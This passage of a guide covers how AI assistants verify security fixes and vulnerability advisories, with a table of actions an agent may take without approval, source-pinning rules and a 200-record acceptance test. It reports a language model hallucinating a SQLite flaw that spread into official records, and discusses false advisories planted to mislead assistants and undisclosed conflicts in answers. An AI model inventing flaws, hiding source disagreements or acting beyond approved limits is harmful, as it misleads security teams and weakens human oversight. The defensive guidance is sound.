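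3. **Verify the signature or checksum.** A checksum shows that a file matches the one its publisher described, but an attacker who controls the download page can change both. A signature is stronger if the team already has the maintainers' key from a trusted source. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes that installers check the publisher's signature and then the registry's before they unpack anything. Even so, an attacker who has stolen the maintainers' account and signing key can pass this check.

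4. **Read the difference.** The assistant should compare 1.4.1 with 1.4.2, including their dependencies and install scripts. It should find the new limit of 256 colours. An unexplained dependency is a reason to stop, since the malicious axios versions used one to install their malware.

5. **Test before and after.** On an isolated machine, a confirmed exploit should work against 1.4.1 and fail against 1.4.2. Ordinary photographs should still open. After the update, the assistant should also check which version the server is actually running, because a program may keep using the old library until it restarts.

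6. **Keep a way back.** The team should save the old version and its settings, and practise restoring them. Going back also restores the flaw, so the plan needs a temporary protection, such as switching off image uploads.

If no official fix exists, the team can apply the last three checks to a workaround. It should also ask what the workaround turns off and who gains access as a result.

### What an agent may do alone

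| Step | Without approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up releases and compare files | Yes | Nothing on the company's systems changes |
| Build and test the update in isolation | Yes | The team can delete the machine |
| Open a pull request | Yes, unless it starts a build with access to passwords | A person still decides whether to merge it |
| Add a new package or download source | No | The company would have to trust new people |
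| Accept a missing signature or a new key | No | Either may be a sign of an attack |
| Install the update on a working server | Only under a standing approval | The update could break the service |
| Change logins, permissions or network access | No | A mistake could open another hole |

A standing approval lets an agent act quickly in cases the team has considered in advance. For example, the agent might install a fix at night if CISA lists the flaw as exploited, the package and branch stay the same, and every check has passed. It should update one server first and stop if anything fails.

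### When attackers are already exploiting the flaw

Some teams wait before installing new releases so that others have time to discover malicious ones. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular GitHub projects had set such a delay in Dependabot, most often seven days. GitHub has since made three days the default for ordinary updates, while security updates remain immediate. The researchers do not consider either period proven best.

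Exempting security updates from the delay is sensible, because attackers can read the advisory too. But if GitHub's curators accepted a false advisory that named a malicious release as the fix, that release might also avoid the delay.

The right delay depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. The table compares two invented cases, in which an unpatched server has a 2% or a 0.01% chance of a break-in each day.

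| Delay | Chance of a break-in, widely exploited flaw | Chance of a break-in, no known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours of checks | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| Three days | 5.9% | 0.03% |
| Seven days | 13.2% | 0.07% |

Assuming a malicious release would do as much harm as a break-in, two hours of checks on the fix for the exploited flaw are worthwhile if they stop a malicious release more than about once in 600 updates. A seven-day wait would have to stop one once in every eight updates, which is implausibly often. For the other flaw, the same wait would have to stop one only about once in 1,400 updates.

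During an active attack, the team should therefore skip the waiting period but keep the checks. It can often reduce the risk of being attacked during the checks by switching off the vulnerable feature first. For the image library, the company could stop accepting uploads, check the release, its signature and the code changes, and run the exploit test. It could then update one server and reopen uploads there while it updates the rest. If the company can't stop uploads, it may have to install the release after the first four checks and finish testing later. A person should make that decision.

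## Choosing and verifying the sources an assistant may rely on

An assistant checking a fix starts from the maintainers' advisory, so it needs to know that the advisory is genuine and current. Some publishers sign machine-readable advisories, which lets a program confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature can't show that the flaw exists. In August 2026, Red Hat's files still listed a product as affected by an invented SQLite flaw. A team should therefore choose a source separately for each kind of claim. An assistant may use blogs, forums and other open sources to find questions to investigate, but not as grounds for action.

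### What CSAF and VEX files contain

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format that lets software read an advisory without interpreting prose. A VEX statement records whether a vulnerability affects particular products, and publishers often write it as a CSAF file. The table shows the main fields of a CSAF advisory about CVE-2026-51302, one of the false SQLite records. NCSC-NL (2026) last changed the advisory on 3 August.

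| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `category` | `csaf_security_advisory` | The kind of document; a VEX file has `csaf_vex` |
| `publisher` | NCSC-NL, a "coordinator" | Who issued it; a software maker would be a "vendor" |
| `title` | Vulnerability fixed in SQLite (withdrawn), in Dutch | A summary for people |
| `tracking.version` | 1.0.1 | Which edition this is |
| `tracking.status` | `final` | The publisher expects no further changes |
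| `product_tree` | Red Hat, sqlite, any version | The products, each with an ID |
| `product_status` | `known_affected` | Which of those products have the flaw |
| `scores` | 10.0, critical | The CVSS score |

The title marks the advisory as withdrawn, and according to the revision history, a language model had hallucinated the flaw. NCSC-NL corrected the text but not the structured fields, so a program that read only the last three rows would still report a critical flaw in every version of Red Hat's SQLite package. NCSC-NL also used pairs of tildes to mark the old sentences as strikethrough, so a retrieval system that strips formatting would present them as ordinary claims.

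Secvisogram's *CSAF Author Guide* ranks the machine-readable version of an advisory above the human-readable version. That ranking doesn't resolve a conflict between a withdrawal notice and a severity score in the same machine-readable file. An assistant should read the title, notes and revision history along with the structured fields, and report any contradiction.

A VEX file sorts products into four groups. For the image library, a Linux distribution might use them like this:

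- **`known_affected`:** package 1.3.2-3, with advice to update.
- **`fixed`:** package 1.3.2-4 and later.
- **`known_not_affected`:** a smaller package built without the faulty code, with that reason given.
- **`under_investigation`:** a new package that nobody has checked yet.

If a product is in none of the groups, the publisher has made no statement about it, so the assistant should not assume it is safe.

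### Who publishes them

Large software makers and some national agencies publish CSAF files. When the standards body OASIS published CSAF 2.0 as a standard, it had received statements of use from Oracle, TIBCO and Germany's federal security office. Red Hat, SUSE, Microsoft and Siemens now publish in the format too. CIRCL's *VEX records*, a public list, held 304,636 entries on 2 October 2026, up from 291,890 on 4 August.

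These totals are a poor measure of how many organisations take part, because one company can supply a file for every CVE that affects its products. The 50 newest entries on 4 August all came from Red Hat, including one for a flaw from 1999.

The totals also don't show how many open-source projects publish their own VEX files. Linux companies publish them for the open-source packages they distribute, but someone who builds the software from the maintainers' code may find none. Many projects use GitHub advisories instead, which are machine-readable in another format. The evidence that an advisory came from the maintainers is then their GitHub account, not their own signature.

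### Checking a file

Ordinary code should carry out these checks before the model sees the file.

1. **Find the publisher's metadata.** The program should start from the publisher's known website. CSAF publishers describe themselves in a file called `provider-metadata.json`, usually in the site's `.well-known/csaf` folder. According to Red Hat's *CSAF VEX documents now generally available*, Red Hat's metadata file gives its signing key and the official locations of its advisories.

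2. **Confirm the key.** On first use, a person should compare the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, with one from a separate trusted source. The program then saves the fingerprint and asks a person about any change.

3. **Check the hash and signature.** As with a software update, a matching hash, or checksum, is not enough on its own, so the program also has to verify the signature with the saved key. Greenbone's *Understanding CSAF 2.0 Stakeholders and Roles* explains that "trusted providers" must supply both, while ordinary providers need not. A missing signature is therefore suspicious in a Red Hat file but may be normal elsewhere.

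4. **Match the contents.** The publisher, document number and CVE number should be the ones the program asked for. A genuine advisory about another flaw would pass the first three checks.

5. **Look for a newer version.** An old file normally keeps its valid signature. The program should compare the file's version and date with the publisher's current copy, or with its list of recent changes. CIRCL shows that Microsoft's VEX file for CVE-2025-6965, a real SQLite flaw, had reached version 8 by November 2026, 15 months after its first release.

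6. **Fetch the current CVE record.** The publisher itself may be out of date. NCSC-NL withdrew its advisory nearly three days after MITRE had rejected the record.

The fifth check would have mattered to anyone who saved the Dutch advisory, *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), on the day it was published. In that first version, NCSC-NL wrote that updates were available for a flaw that did not exist.

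### Origin, integrity and truth

A valid signature is strong evidence of a file's origin (who issued it) and integrity (that nobody has changed it since), as long as the key belongs to the publisher and nobody has stolen it. The truth of the file's claims about the software depends on the work the publisher did before signing.

Red Hat's temporary 10.0 rating of CVE-2026-51302 was unverified, yet it spread to several official documents that appeared to support each other. The Dutch agency NCSC-NL issued its advisory at 08:59 UTC on 29 July, more than eight hours after the score reached the agency's vulnerability log. The PDF version (NCSC-NL, 2026) gives the score as "10.0 CRITICAL" and refers readers to Red Hat's page. Eighty seconds after the advisory was issued, the log linked another source to the CVE and recorded the CVE as "valid". The new source was probably the advisory itself, since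 NCSC-NL lists its advisories among the log's sources.

It is unclear whether any signed file contained the 10.0 score. Two of NCSC-NL's CSAF files contained it, but CSAF signatures are separate files, so these two don't show whether NCSC-NL signed them. In its log, NCSC-NL gives its source as Red Hat's general data service, not a VEX file. Red Hat states that it signs every CSAF file. If it published a VEX file for this CVE while its rating was 10.0, that file was presumably signed and probably contained the score, but no surviving copy confirms this.

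Red Hat's later files are better evidence. On 4 August, four days after the rejection, its VEX file for CVE-2026-51302 listed one product as affected, four as fixed and 106 as not affected, according to CIRCL. Under Red Hat's policy, that file was signed. No product can be affected by a flaw that does not exist, or contain a fix for one, so the signed file was almost certainly wrong about five products. Red Hat's files for two of the other five SQLite records that JFrog tested also listed products as fixed. Its files for the remaining three records correctly listed all 108 products as not affected.

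Red Hat's corrected web page, *CVE-2026-51304*, now includes a statement that the flaw is fictitious, but the paragraph above that statement still describes how a remote attacker could exploit the flaw. An assistant that retrieves the page in pieces could easily get that paragraph without the correction.

### Which source to use for which claim

Source pinning means deciding in advance which source an assistant may use to settle each kind of claim. A source can be reliable for some claims but not others. Red Hat is the best authority on which of its packages contain a fix, but it was wrong about whether the SQLite flaws existed.

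| Claim | First source | Fallback | If both are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | The maintainers' advisory or the code change that fixes it | A check of the cited code, or a confirmed test | Report it as unconfirmed, not as false |
| Affected versions | A current advisory or VEX file from whoever built the installed copy | A reviewed GitHub advisory | Treat the software as affected until someone has checked |
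| Fix | The same builder's advisory, confirmed in the official registry | The maintainers' code change | Report that no fix is known, and consider a temporary protection |
| Exploitation in the wild | CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | The maker or a national response team | Report no confirmed exploitation; do not lower the priority |
| Exploit code | A repository that the finder's established website links to | VulnCheck's curated list | Report that no trusted exploit is known; do not run one from a search |

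The current CVE record is not in the first row because it shows only whether the CNA still stands behind the report. The assistant should still fetch it every time and stop any automatic action if the record has been rejected. It should also read the stated reason, because a rejection may be temporary. MITRE rejected CVE-2026-25251 because its information source was under review, and GCVE (2026) reproduces a notice that the record may be published later. The assistant should recheck such a record after a few weeks.

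Some software maintainers publish no machine-readable advisories. SQLite, for example, has a web page with a table of CVE numbers, fixed versions and comments. An assistant can copy the table into a structured form, but it should keep the original wording and the page's date. The comments contain information that a version range leaves out. One entry, CVE-2021-45346, is labelled "misinformation", and several others describe bugs in separate programs that use SQLite.

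A flaw can also be fixed long before it gets a CVE number. SQLite's developers fixed the bug behind CVE-2025-7458 in March 2023, but its number dates from 2025, so for more than a year after the fix was public, a search for a CVE number would have found nothing. If a flaw is missing from the table, the next places to look are SQLite's release notes and code changes.

Links to the code changes that fix a flaw can help separate real vulnerability records from invented ones. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11824 (GCVE-0-2026-11824)* (2026), a real SQLite record, links to two specific code changes and to the release notes for version 3.53.2. The fabricated CVE-2026-51302 also linked to SQLite's code, but only to the current copy of a whole source file, which anyone could cite. The assistant should open the link and find the change that removes the flaw.

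### The argument over strict pinning

Under strict pinning, an assistant ignores everything except the chosen sources. An attacker has to deceive or break into one of a few publishers, and cannot succeed just by getting a web page to rank well. The answers are also easier to check, because a person can repeat the few lookups behind them. An assistant following the table above would have called CVE-2026-51302 unconfirmed from the first day, since SQLite's developers had published nothing about it. But an assistant pinned to Red Hat or NCSC-NL for every claim would have repeated the 10.0 score.

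But some official sources are slow to provide fixes. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11822 (GCVE-0-2026-11822)* (2026) covers a memory flaw in SQLite's text search that could let an attacker run code. Red Hat had an entry for it within an hour of the record's publication on 9 June, but was still issuing updates for its products on 24 August, 76 days later (Red Hat, 2026). A user of one of those products would have learned of the flaw from the pinned source, but would have needed another way to reduce the risk while waiting for an update.

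Makers may also deny or play down real flaws. SQLite's developers say on their website that CVEs about SQLite "probably do not apply" to readers' use of it, since an attacker usually has to be able to run SQL commands or supply a database file. On 21 November 2026, however, EPSS gave CVE-2025-6965 a 74% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for 99% of vulnerabilities. Both assessments could be right, because EPSS estimates whether attackers will use a flaw anywhere, while SQLite's developers are describing typical applications. Their general advice would badly mislead a team whose application accepts SQL from strangers.

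Early warnings and corrections often appear on open sites. For example, NCSC-NL (2026) warned of a new flaw in GeoTools, a library for geographic data, before the flaw had a CVE number. The agency saw more scanning and attempted abuse but no large-scale break-ins, and the maintainers had already released fixes in versions 35.1, 34.5 and 33.6. An assistant that started every search from a CVE number would have missed this information.

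The first good information about the SQLite records was a comment on a bug tracker. In the entry Nair opened, Khartskhaev called two of the records bogus almost 20 hours before NCSC-NL published its advisory on a third record from the same batch.

A sensible compromise is to let the assistant read open sources but limit the actions it can take in response. A blog post, forum comment or new CVE record may prompt it to open a ticket, query the pinned sources, inspect the code or prepare an update in isolation. It should not install software, change settings, close a ticket or lower a priority based on such a source until a pinned source or the team's own test has confirmed the claim. The rule must also cover reassuring claims, because an attacker gains more from a false "not vulnerable" than from a false alarm.

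For GeoTools, a report of unusual traffic would have led the assistant to the maintainers' advisory, and the team could have updated without waiting for a CVE number. For SQLite, the CVE record and Khartskhaev's comment would have raised different questions, and the assistant would then have checked the code instead of searching for a patch.

This approach takes time, since anyone can publish enough false warnings to keep a team busy. The team can reduce the work by grouping copies of the same claim and starting with software it runs on the internet. Each question also needs a deadline and a person responsible, or a real warning could wait indefinitely for a software maker that never responds. If the deadline passes, that person can choose a temporary protection, such as switching off a feature.

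According to NCSC-NL's *Security Advisories*, the agency covers only a fraction of known vulnerabilities and asks organisations to use its advisories as an extra trigger alongside their own filtering.

### Changes at the CVE Program

Under version 4.2.0 of the CNA rules, which the CVE Program approved on 20 August 2026, CNAs still rely on judgement, so a CVE record is not a safe source for whether a flaw exists. The CVE Program decided to open the vote on these rules on 5 August, five days after MITRE rejected the SQLite records, so most of the text was probably written before the incident.

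The same meeting produced a plan to add explanatory notes to records that bundle several flaws. These notes matter for pinning because a status of "fixed" may apply to only some of the flaws in such a record.

The CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* could be more useful. It lets suppliers, meaning companies whose products contain somebody else's software (as when Microsoft ships curl), add the status of their own products to an existing CVE record. This information goes in a separate section whose short name ends in "-SADP", and an assistant that fetches the record gets it in the same request. The live phase was due to run from 1 April to 31 July 2026, with a review to follow.

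By 12 May, RogoLabs' *SADP Tracker* had counted 793 records with supplier data, all from Siemens. Each listed affected products and references, but none had a severity score. Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* explains that the company does not yet include products it knows to be unaffected. For now, the data can show that a Siemens product is vulnerable, but a product missing from the data may be unaffected or may not have been added yet.

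The assistant should use a supplier's section only for that supplier's products. The CVE Program expects that suppliers may disagree with the CNA about severity, because a flaw can be more or less dangerous in a different product. A supplier that doubts the flaw exists at all has to use the normal dispute process.

Agreement among suppliers may not confirm that a flaw is real. A supplier might list a product as affected only because it contains the named library, without testing the flaw. If suppliers had done this with the false SQLite records, a single CVE record could have seemed to contain confirmation from several companies. The CVE Program has also noted that a supplier's additions should not surprise the original project, which is a good reason to tell the maintainers first.

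### An acceptance test

Before relying on an assistant, a team can test it on 200 records whose correct answers are known.

| Kind | Number | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | CVE-2026-11822, fixed in SQLite 3.53.2 | Accept it and cite the maintainers' fix |
| Fabricated | 50 | CVE-2026-51302 as it stood on 29 July | Report that the code contradicts it |
| Outdated | 50 | The first version of NCSC-NL's advisory | Find the withdrawal |
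| Altered | 50 | A genuine VEX file with one version number changed | Reject the copy and fetch the original |

Some of the outdated records should contradict themselves. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51261* (2026), a page from Spain's cyber security institute, shows both a rejection notice and a severity score of 9.8. Some of the true records should have no CVE number or come from a slow vendor, so that the test also detects overly strict pinning.

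Most of the fabricated records should be new, since a model may recall well-known cases from its training. The team should keep these records and the altered files on a private system where no outside search engine can find them.

The team then counts three things:

- **False claims accepted.** The assistant presented a fabricated, outdated or altered claim as fact. The worst possible result is 150.
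- **True claims refused.** It called a real flaw false, or called it unconfirmed when a pinned source or the code could have confirmed it. The worst possible result is 50.
- **Conflicts reported.** Where the available sources disagreed, it gave both claims, their dates and the check that would decide between them. The team should mark these cases before the test, so that it knows the total.

All three counts are necessary. An assistant that rejected every record would accept no false claims but would refuse all 50 true ones. One that called every record unconfirmed would do just as badly on the second count. An assistant could also pick the right side every time without disclosing the disagreement, but users would then be unable to notice if it later picked the wrong one.

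An assistant that accepts none of the 50 fabricated records could still have a true error rate of about 6% on similar records. An agent therefore needs a stricter standard. The team should count separately every change the agent makes because of a false claim, and one such change is enough reason to withdraw its permission to act alone. The team should repeat the test with new records whenever it changes the model, the retrieval system or a pinned source.
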